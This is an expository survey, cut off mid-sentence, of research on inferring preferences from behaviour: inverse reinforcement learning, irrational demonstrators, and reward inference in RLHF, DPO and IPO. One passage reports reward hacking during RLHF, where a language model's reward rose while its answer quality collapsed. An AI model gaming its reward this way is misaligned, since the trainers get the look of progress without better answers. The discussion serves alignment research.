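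Skalse and colleagues find that most of the kinds of data they study are enough to train an optimal agent in the same environment, including noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour. Perfectly consistent comparisons are sometimes not enough, because they reveal only the order of preferences. A robot in an uncertain environment may have to choose between gambles, and the right choice can depend on how strong the preferences are.

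Harmless ambiguities can cause problems in a new environment. If someone locked a door between squares 2 and 3, the original agent would turn around and have the coffee, but a robot trained to dislike walking left would push against the door forever.

Repairing the slippery floor could cause a different mistake. Suppose the observer has inferred that tea is worth 5 and slipping is worth 20, when the true rewards are 10 and 0. On the slippery floor, both sets of rewards lead the agent from square 1 to the tea. Once the floor is dry, the agent still prefers the tea, which is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 from square 1, to the coffee, which is worth 5. But a robot using the inferred rewards takes the coffee, because it values the tea at only 0.81 × 5 = 4.05.

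Skalse and colleagues prove that such mistakes can be arbitrarily large. Whatever expected rewards we choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities change in the new environment, some reward function produces them there and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. The proof requires rewards that depend on the successor state, so it does not apply when an observer has good reason to rule these out. The locked door example shows that rewards that depend only on states and actions can also mislead.

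Human correction can limit how many mistakes a learner makes. Amin and colleagues consider a learner that faces a series of tasks, possibly chosen by an adversary. A person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the learner's policy falls short by more than ε. The learner tracks which rewards are still possible and acts on the central one, and each demonstration rules out the rewards on one side of that centre. If d numbers describe the reward, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, and no method can guarantee fewer than the order of d log(1/ε).

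The learner may never identify the reward. If the same task comes up every time, the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, but it will learn nothing more about what the person wants.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Even an observer who knows an agent's utilities may fail to predict it in a new environment, because its choice also depends on what it believes will happen there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on what the observer can predict. Their main results assume that:

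- The observer sees the circumstances of each decision, the decision itself and the resulting utility, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The observer has enough data to know the probabilities of the outcomes of every possible decision, including those the agent rarely makes.
- The agent's own model of the world gives the same probabilities in the original environment.
- The agent always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model.

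The observer does not know what the agent believes causes those probabilities. This reverses the usual IRL problem, where the observer knows how the environment works but not the reward.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In the original data, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Among these patients, A always works and B works half the time. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level, and A seems the obvious choice.

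But the data do not show how the other 60% of patients would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure. If A would fail for all of them and B would always work, A would succeed for 40% of all patients and B for 80%. In another model that fits the same data, A succeeds for 80% and B for 20%. The AI might believe either model, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

When utility is either 0 or 1 and there is no other information about the patient, the bound on the utility gap Δ between A and B in the new environment is

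Δ ≥ P_A(z, success) + P_B(z, failure) − 1.

Here z is the blood pressure that the drug produces, and P_A and P_B are probabilities in the original data under each treatment. In the example, the lower bound is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Swapping the treatments in the formula shows that Δ is at most 0.8. If that blood pressure had occurred naturally in 80% of patients, with the same success rates among them, the lower bound would have been 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, and the observer could have been sure that the AI would not choose B.

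Bellot and colleagues prove that these bounds are the best possible from such data. Data from several environments can narrow them. But if the observer and the AI know that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no amount of data from the original environment can rule out any decision.

The bounds also become useless if the observer doesn't know the AI's utilities and can't assume any link between them and the outcomes in the data. If a treatment that works by the doctors' measure has at least a 90% chance of also working by the AI's own measure, the lower bound for A over B is −0.64, compared with −0.4 if the measures are identical and −1 if no link is assumed.

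The second assumption in the list is hard to meet when the agent is near-deterministic. If the AI had always prescribed A, the observer would have no data on what B does. Bellot and colleagues therefore exclude fully deterministic policies from the data, and suggest that an AI may provide the missing evidence if it explores for a while before settling on a policy.

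## Simulated demonstrators who make mistakes

An agent that explores shows an observer what its less preferred actions lead to, while an agent that makes mistakes can reveal how much it cares about getting things right. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this on simulated people in *Human irrationality*. Contrary to their expectations, people who made certain kinds of mistake revealed more than perfectly rational people did, as long as the observer knew how they erred.

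Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so inferences about it can't be checked. Each simulated person moved around one of 20 randomly generated Markov decision processes with 10 states and 2 actions. Every action led to one of two next states, with random probabilities. Moves out of three of the states earned a reward, and each of these rewards had four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the environment and exactly how the person planned. It watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reward function.

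The observer's score was the log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the observer finally assigned to the true reward function. If all 64 reward functions are equally likely at the start, an observer who learns nothing scores 6 bits, and one who becomes certain of the right answer scores 0.

A rational person in these simulations chooses the action with the highest optimal value Q. Chan and colleagues changed one part of that calculation at a time to produce eight types of irrationality, and varied the strength of each:

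| Type | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Chooses better actions more often, but not always |
| Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable the results of actions are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good results, or of bad ones |
| Prospect bias | Weighs losses differently from gains, and responds less and less to larger amounts |
| Extremal | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
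| Myopic discount | Uses too low a discount rate γ |
| Myopic planning | Looks only a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

Every type except prospect bias had at least one setting that beat the rational person, given enough data. With 30 steps, a certain degree of optimism did best, followed by the illusion of control and then by Boltzmann choice with β = 10. Many other settings did worse than rationality, especially extreme ones. At β = 0, for example, choices are random and reveal nothing about preferences.

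The name "illusion of control" is misleading for the setting that did so well, because the simulated demonstrators in that setting underestimated their control. They believed that every possible result of an action was almost equally likely, so they would treat a 90% chance as about 55%.

### Behaviour that varies with the reward

A second experiment shows how a mistake can be informative. Simulated people cross a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice, where falling into a hole gives a reward of −10 and each of two reward squares is worth between 0 and 4. In one layout, a rational person walks around the hole to a square worth 4, whether the other square is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the other square if it is worth 1. This plan is worse, but an observer can learn something from it about the less valuable square's value.

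The short-sighted person always does the same thing in the same situation, so the extra information comes from different rewards leading to different policies, not from noise. Chan and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy can carry at most log₂(number of actions) bits per state, or 10 bits in their random processes, which is more than the 6 bits needed. In an extreme case, an irrational agent's whole policy could encode its reward function, while a rational agent's policy would be the same for every reward. Chan and colleagues call this kind of irrationality contrived.

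They also simulated a driver merging into a lane that contains two slower cars. The driver plans a few time steps ahead, acts and plans again. The observer has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on keeping to a target speed, which takes 2 bits:

| Planning horizon | Information gain (natural logarithms) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 1.00 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.81 |
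| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.01 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merges between the two cars whatever the weight on speed, but with the shorter horizons, a driver who cares enough about speed goes off the road to overtake. The observer would gain 1 bit if two of the four weights led to overtaking and 0.81 bits if only one did, so the results fit this explanation closely.

A different inference method gave a similar result. The cosine similarity between the inferred and true rewards (1 is a perfect match) was 0.999, 0.940 and 0.350 for the three horizons. The researchers started this method's search from the true weights, which made the inference easier, and they tested only one traffic scene. The driving results illustrate the effect well but give little idea of how common it is.

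### An advantage that only mistakes reveal

Chan and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational agent can also be far more informative than a rational one. Suppose tea is better than coffee by an unknown amount θ, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. The observer needs 3 bits of information to determine θ.

A rational agent takes tea for all eight values of θ, so its policy carries 0 bits about θ. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the log odds of taking tea are βθ, so its policy is different for each value. At β = 1, it takes tea 73.1% of the time if θ is 1, 88.1% if θ is 2 and 95.3% if θ is 3. An observer who knows β and the exact probability can calculate θ and gains all 3 bits. With 1,024 possible values, the Boltzmann-rational agent's policy would carry 10 bits and the rational agent's would still carry none, so the advantage has no upper limit.

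The size of θ matters when the environment changes. Chan and colleagues give an example in which the new choice is between nothing and a gamble that yields a reward of either θ or −1. The right decision depends on how large θ is, which the rational agent's earlier behaviour doesn't reveal.

### Exact policies and finite records

The proof assumes that the observer knows the agent's exact policy, which would require unlimited observations. At β = 10 and θ = 1, the agent takes coffee with probability 1/(1 + e¹⁰), so an observer waits about 22,000 choices for one mistake. To see how much this matters, suppose θ is equally likely to be 1 or 2:

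| β | Choices per mistake if θ = 1 | Choices per mistake if θ = 2 | Bits from the exact policy | Bits from one choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 1 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 56 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 149 | 22,000 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million | 1 | 0.00002 |

The exact policy identifies θ at every finite β above zero, and gives 0 bits about θ only if the agent never errs. But a single choice gives about 1,400 times less information at β = 10 than at β = 2. At β = 10, the observer would have to see some 66,000 choices without a mistake before rejecting θ = 1 at the usual 5% level, so the reward becomes impractical to infer long before the agent is deterministic.

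The simulations with random processes don't have this weakness, because they measured what an observer learns from at most 30 steps. Boltzmann choice at β = 10 did well in them, probably because the two actions in some states were almost equally good. When the actions' values differ by 0.1, a demonstrator with β = 10 still picks the worse one about 27% of the time.

The observer also has to understand how mistakes depend on the size of the gaps. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. They first assume only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then learn the best action by copying the person's latest choice, but no method can guarantee that its reward estimates will become accurate.

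If the person's choices instead approach a Boltzmann policy with a known β, the observer can recover the rewards from how often the person chooses each option, once the observer fixes the rewards' total by convention. Both people make mistakes early on, but only the second keeps making them at a rate that depends on how much reward each mistake loses.

### Assuming the wrong kind of mistake

The main objection to learning from mistakes is that the observer has to know how the agent errs. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated every simulated person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial probabilities. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between types of irrationality.

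Evidence can make an observer's predictions worse, and log loss heavily penalises confident errors. An observer who considers all 64 reward functions equally likely has a log loss of 6 bits, while one who is misled into giving the true reward function a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a log loss of about 10 bits.

In the ice grid, for example, a short-sighted person may walk to the lower reward square because the upper one is too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice would conclude that the lower square is worth nearly as much as the upper one, or more.

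A roughly correct model often did better than the Boltzmann assumption. In many cases the observer only had to know the type of irrationality, not its strength. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for the other also did less harm than assuming Boltzmann choice. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an observer who wants to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one still needs a precise model.

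The choice of model can reverse the inferred preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) considers someone who eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that treats departures from the best choice as random noise infers that this person prefers doughnuts.

Their own model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of d divides a reward by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and d in days, a person would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. Such a person may set out for the café and give in to the doughnut shop on the way. Under this model, the probability that the person prefers the café is 0.59, and higher if heavy noise is considered unlikely beforehand.

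Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar walks, and the participants rated explanations involving temptation highest. This shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either are correct about the walker.

### Separating values from planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behaviour is enough to learn both a person's values and their mistakes without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. Behaviour reveals only the resulting policy, p(R).

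Their theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove it, take the planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. The tea drinker's behaviour, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | Takes what it likes most |
| Coffee | Takes what it likes least |
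| Nothing | Takes tea regardless |
| To do exactly what it does | Takes what it likes most |

An observer could narrow down an optimal agent's reward function by changing the environment. That doesn't work if the agent may make mistakes, because a planner specifies what the agent does in every environment, and each pairing of a planner and a reward function can be extended to fit whatever the agent does next. A cautious policy doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible under any policy. The helper can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour.

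Most people would dismiss the last three descriptions as needlessly strange, and a natural way to justify this is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then argue as follows:

1. Applying p to R produces the policy, so a program for any pair that fits can easily be turned into a program for the policy. No pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
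2. A pair with no reward and a planner that always produces the policy needs only a few more symbols than the policy. So does a pair that rewards the agent for following the policy and has a planner that grabs the most immediate reward.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and adds very little to the program. So an agent that wants something and pursues it is about as simple as one that wants the opposite and pursues its own wishes backwards.

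The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any pair a short description. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude the simplest absurd pairs, but not a mixture that combines two of them, using one in some states and the other in the rest.

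Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify every human bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and centuries of work have not produced a simple rule for separating values from errors.

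This is the weakest part of the argument. It shows that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If behaviour results from goals and biases, the shortest program for it might work by calculating them, and the sensible pair would then be about as simple as any other. Physicists seem to face a similar problem, since a "law" that merely lists every event could replace the real laws, but they can test their laws with new experiments. Experiments can't distinguish two pairs with the same policy, because both predict the same behaviour. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest, the pair with the opposite reward is almost as simple.

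### What else an observer can use

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a small set of assumptions beyond simplicity will be enough to infer preferences. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour.

An observer could also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The same move fits both explanations, but a program that estimated her chances from the cards would look different from one that used Bob's manner. To use this evidence, the observer must know what the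 quantities inside the program, or inside Alice's brain, stand for.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes another approach, which is to collect behaviour on tasks whose rewards researchers already know or can label. A program can then learn to infer rewards from behaviour without anyone specifying the person's biases. For example, if someone always takes a long detour to a goal that researchers know they want, the program can learn not to treat detours as evidence of dislike. This works only if people err in similar ways on the tasks where their rewards are unknown. The labels also have to be right, and with real people researchers can rarely check them.

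Economists sometimes treat rewards as known so that they can infer beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player who is serving, and whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. It also warns that when researchers have to assume people's beliefs, a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. But some predictions about new situations are the same for every reward that fits the behaviour, so an observer who needs only those predictions doesn't have to work out which reward is right.

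### Models that are slightly wrong

Any model of how people err will be approximate, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model become large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which modeling errors an observer can tolerate.

If the observer only needs to know the best actions in the original environment, the Boltzmann model gives the right answer for any agent that takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often. If the observer also needs to rank every possible policy, the model tolerates only a wrong β, which multiplies all the rewards by the same factor. A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates neither kind of error.

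None of these models can guarantee a good answer if the observer has the discount rate or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong. If the potential-shaping rewards in the corridor were a thousand times larger, the agent would gain 9,000 whenever it entered the middle square and lose 10,000 whenever it left. At γ = 0.9, these amounts would still cancel out for an agent approaching the square. But an observer who thought γ was 0.91 would calculate that the agent loses 100 by crossing the square, far more than either drink is worth. If the agent then walked through the square to the tea, the observer would wrongly conclude that it cannot have these rewards.

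Few real agents are likely to have such enormous, almost perfectly balanced rewards. The theorem covers every possible reward function, including these, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that large errors are common.

Skalse and Abate also prove that if a model's choice probabilities vary smoothly with the reward, a tiny change in the observed policy can lead to a completely different inferred reward. An agent that takes tea 50.1% of the time and one that takes it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. This theorem has a similar limitation because, as Skalse and Abate point out, their proof relies on agents like these, which are almost indifferent between their options.

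*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In the worst case, for tasks with a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But constructing this case requires changing the person's probabilities at exactly the actions the observer happens to see.

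They exclude such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the numbers that describe the reward, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model.

They measure the model's error by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another. Halving this error halves the limit on the reward's error. In gridworlds and a simulated Moon landing, including tests with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' results, since treating a very short-sighted person as Boltzmann-rational is not a small error.

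The guarantee is much weaker for near-deterministic agents. For a choice between tea and coffee with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is also the Fisher information about the gap. If the gap could be as large as 8 logits, c can be no more than about 0.0003, and the upper bound on the squared error is about 6,000 times the error in the model. Even a very accurate model of the agent's mistakes would guarantee little about how strongly the agent prefers tea.

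## Training a language model on unanimous labels

Developers who train language models on people's comparisons also rely on a model of how people choose. Most of their data look unanimous because people usually compare each pair of answers only once. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically starts with a language model that has already learned from examples of good answers. Developers fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to comparisons of its answers, then train the language model to give answers with high rewards.

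The reward model may be badly wrong about answers unlike the ones people compared. To limit the damage, developers penalise the language model for moving away from its starting version, which serves as the reference. For each prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y, E_π is an average over the policy's answers, and the KL weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

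### The best policy under a KL penalty

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging the solution gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

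Substituting this for the reward turns the training objective into λ log Z(x) − λ × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* match, so π* maximizes the objective.

Suppose a model must recommend tea or coffee, and the reference recommends each half the time. If tea has a reward of 2 and coffee a reward of 0, the trained model recommends tea 88% of the time at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, it recommends coffee about once in 485 million replies. With an even reference, the trained model's choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, so a developer can make its choices near-deterministic just by lowering λ.

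The rearranged equation is also the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The term λ log Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, let

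h = log(π(w|x) / π(l|x)) − log(π_ref(w|x) / π_ref(l|x)).

This log-ratio gap, h, measures how far training has shifted the log odds between the two answers. The reward gap is λh, and the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed preference is 1/(1 + exp(−λh)). DPO adjusts the language model directly to make the observed preferences as probable as possible.

Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes neither the comparisons between those answers nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent any reward function up to a constant of this kind for each prompt. A policy can therefore show how much better one answer to a prompt is than another, but not whether both are good or both are bad.

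### When one answer always wins

If a fraction q of people prefer tea, the ideal DPO policy shifts the log odds by

h = (1/λ) × log(q / (1 − q)).

Starting from an even reference, the trained model recommends tea with these probabilities:

| People who prefer tea | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 53% | 80% | 99.9999% |
| 99% | 61% | 99% | Almost 100% |
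| 99.99% | 72% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A strong penalty keeps the model close to the reference in every row except the last, where everyone prefers tea. The fitted reward gap there is infinite, as it was for the tea drinker who never had coffee. It remains infinite when divided by λ, so Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the best policy never recommends coffee, whatever λ is.

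The last row matters even when people disagree, because each pair has so few labels. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by people's votes. The Arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, whereas an answer in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in one comparison. If 80% of people prefer tea to coffee, a single label makes the preference look unanimous. One time in five, that label favours coffee, and a policy fitted perfectly to it would recommend only coffee.

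Because a language model shares its parameters across prompts, conflicting labels on similar answers can restrain it, much as repeated comparisons would. But developers often remove the closest comparisons. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar quality before using DPO. When the researchers included such pairs in training, with one answer still marked as the winner, the trained models stayed closer to the reference model but translated and summarised less well. Labelling the pairs as ties, and using a version of DPO that allows for ties, avoided this loss.

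Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also tested DPO on three possible answers, with one comparison of each pair. The first answer beat both others and the second beat the third. For every λ they tried, the probability DPO gave the first answer approached 1. Ford's condition predicts this, since the third answer never wins.

Standard RLHF may be less prone to this problem than DPO because developers keep the reward model from fitting its data perfectly, for example by stopping training early or penalising large rewards. The rewards then stay finite, and λ works as intended. But the size of the reward gap on a unanimous pair depends on those training choices as well as on the labels.

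### A finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different solution, identity preference optimisation (IPO). They describe RLHF and DPO as maximising the average log odds that the model's answer beats another answer, minus the KL penalty. Log odds have no upper limit. IPO replaces them with the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1.

Suppose everyone prefers tea, and the other answer is equally likely to be tea or coffee. Tea wins with probability 3/4, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, and coffee wins with probability 1/4. The difference is 1/2, so the best policy has a log-ratio gap of

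h = 1/(2λ).

When the reference is evenly split, the model recommends tea with probability 0.993 at λ = 0.1, 0.62 at λ = 1, and 0.51 at λ = 10. A larger penalty therefore keeps the model closer to the reference, even though the labels are unanimous.

To train the model on actual comparisons, IPO minimises the average of

(h − 1/(2λ))².

DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, but this loss starts to rise once h passes the target.

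The target comes from the regulariser and does not measure how strongly anyone prefers tea. A developer who changes λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the target from 0.5 to 5 without collecting any new labels. If people compare only two answers to each prompt, multiplying h by λ to recover the reward gap gives 1/2 for every unanimous pair.

IPO retains some cardinal information when people disagree. If a fraction q prefer tea, minimizing the average loss over both kinds of label gives h = (2q − 1)/(2λ). But it compresses strong preferences. When q rises from 99% to 99.99%, the Bradley-Terry gap doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 logits, while the IPO gap at λ = 1 rises only from 0.49 to 0.4999.

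The gap also depends on which answers people compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the best IPO policy from the preference probabilities, the reference policy and the distribution of sampled answers. If we add water as a third answer, everyone ranks it last, and people compare all three pairs equally often, the tea–coffee gap falls from 1/(2λ) to 1/(3λ), although nobody has changed their mind about tea or coffee.

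### Recovering the reward from the policy

For a policy trained by the original RLHF objective, an observer can use the DPO identity to recover the reward gap:

r(x, tea) − r(x, coffee) = λ × (the policy's log odds of tea − the reference's log odds of tea).

In the earlier example with λ = 0.1, the policy's log odds are 20 and the reference's are 0, so the reward gap is 2. The policy almost always chooses the same answer, but an observer who knows its exact probabilities loses no information about the gap. For answers longer than one token, the observer adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens.

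An observer who sees only sampled answers learns much less. If the model recommends tea a thousand times and coffee never, the lower limit on the log odds is 5.8, the same as for a thousand mornings of tea. The reward gap could therefore be anything above about 0.58.

Recovering the reward from exact probabilities requires three assumptions:

- **The observer knows the reference.** If the reference had actually recommended tea nine times in ten, the true reward gap would be 1.78 instead of 2. At λ = 1, the same mistake would change the estimate by 2.2.
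- **The observer knows λ.** An observer who thinks λ is 0.05 will halve every reward gap. The ratios between gaps will still be right.
- **Training has converged.** The identity describes the best possible policy, which a real model may not reach because its training stops early or its network cannot represent that policy.

An outside researcher who has only the finished model may know neither the reference model nor λ. Treating the finished model's logits directly as utilities would mix the rewards with the reference model's existing tendencies.

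DPO makes the first two assumptions easy to meet, because developers who use it choose the reference and λ. But training never converges on a unanimous pair. With plain gradient descent on a single pair, once the gap is large, raising λh by one more logit multiplies the total number of steps needed by about 2.7. The implied reward gap then mostly reflects how long the developers trained the model.

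Even when all three assumptions hold, the identity recovers only the reward used in training. If a reward model gave tea a gap of 2 because its developers stopped fitting it at that point, an observer can recover the 2 exactly and still not know how much the labellers cared about tea.

### Bounded rewards

Limiting the reward is another way to keep the KL penalty effective. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward model's score r with

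1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the reference model. The result is the estimated probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference's answer, so it lies between 0 and 1, like the reward in IPO. At λ = 0.1, a reward with this range can multiply the reference's odds between two answers by at most exp(10), or about 22,000.

Fu and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma2-2B, with several versions of the reward. Another language model then judged its answers against those it gave before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length:

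| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled using the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% |
| Estimated probability of beating the reference's answer | 70.8% |

The unmodified reward kept rising during training while the quality of the answers collapsed. Clipping did not help, perhaps because the limits rise with the running average. The bounded probability led to a large improvement, but the improvement was smaller with a training algorithm that does not train a separate network to predict future rewards.

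The bounded reward makes training more stable by discarding most of the information about large gaps. An answer 5 logits better than the reference's gets a reward of 0.993, and one 10 logits better gets 0.99995. Even if the second answer prevents a serious harm, training favors it only very slightly over the first.

A prior can also limit the reward model itself. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a model to predict a probability distribution over the chance that people prefer the first answer. A penalty of weight w keeps this distribution close to a uniform prior. They prove that, for a pair whose label favours the first answer, the loss is lowest when the predicted average chance is

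(1 + 1/w) / (2 + 1/w).

At w = 1, this probability is 2/3, a gap of 0.7 logits. At w = 0.05, it is 21/22, or 3.0 logits, which matches the estimate Newman's prior gives after 20 mornings of tea. The penalty thus makes one label count as 1/w wins, for whatever w the developer chooses.

The model also reads example comparisons before judging a new pair, and training gives the penalty less weight when there are more examples. With more examples, the model's accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5% to 70.8%. This shows that it learned from the examples which answer to prefer, but accuracy does not measure whether its reward gaps are the right size.

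*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) instead strengthens the penalty. Suppose the reference gives an answer once in a million replies and the trained policy always gives it. The KL divergence is only log(1,000,000), or 13.8, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself and would be about a million. They prove that the resulting method is more robust when the comparisons cover some answers poorly. Their proof assumes that the true rewards have a finite range, which rules out truly unanimous preferences, though a single label can still look unanimous.

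### Exact and noisy labels

Reward models don't need noisy labels to learn which answers are good. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much a policy can improve when it learns from M comparisons and its KL divergence from the reference is at most K. In their theoretical model, the average improvement in true reward is at most

s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

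where s is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The same limit applies whether the better answer always wins or the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. In both cases, Aouad and colleagues construct comparisons that let a policy achieve the same rate of growth, though noise can lower the constant.

The test used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, with each answer in only one pair, and smaller reward models were trained on the labels. In one version, the answer with the higher true reward always won. In the other, Bradley-Terry noise reversed 33.6% of the labels.

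The improvement grew roughly with √(log M) in both versions. For the smallest reward model, used to pick the best of many answers, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with exact labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. A curve based on log M fit almost as well with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones, so these results do not firmly establish the square root. Both kinds of label produced steady but slowing improvement as M grew.

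A policy that improves on average may still fall far short of the best one. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers a model that has learned several strategies and must decide which to use for each prompt. Suppose the model can't tell hard maths problems from easy ones. Checking every step makes its answers to two easy problems slightly worse, because the answers are longer, but makes its answer to one hard problem much better. Exact comparisons favour not checking by two to one, even if checking would be far better overall.

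Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen with any learning algorithm, even with unlimited exact comparisons. For some utilities, the best available policy outperforms the learned one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They find the problem remains when the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores, where the odds equal the ratio of the two answers' utilities. Multiplying every utility on one prompt by a hundred leaves those odds unchanged, so we can't infer which prompts matter most even from noisy labels of this kind.

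### Asking how much better an answer is

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would rate the two improvements as equally important.

No algorithm can always find the best model from ordinal labels alone. Suppose one model fixes the medical advice, another fixes the spelling, and no available model does both. Two developers could agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which fix matters more. Their labels would be identical, so the algorithm would choose the same model for both developers, and one would get the wrong model.

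Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected more than 25,000 responses. Their version of DPO minimises the average of

(λh − v)²,

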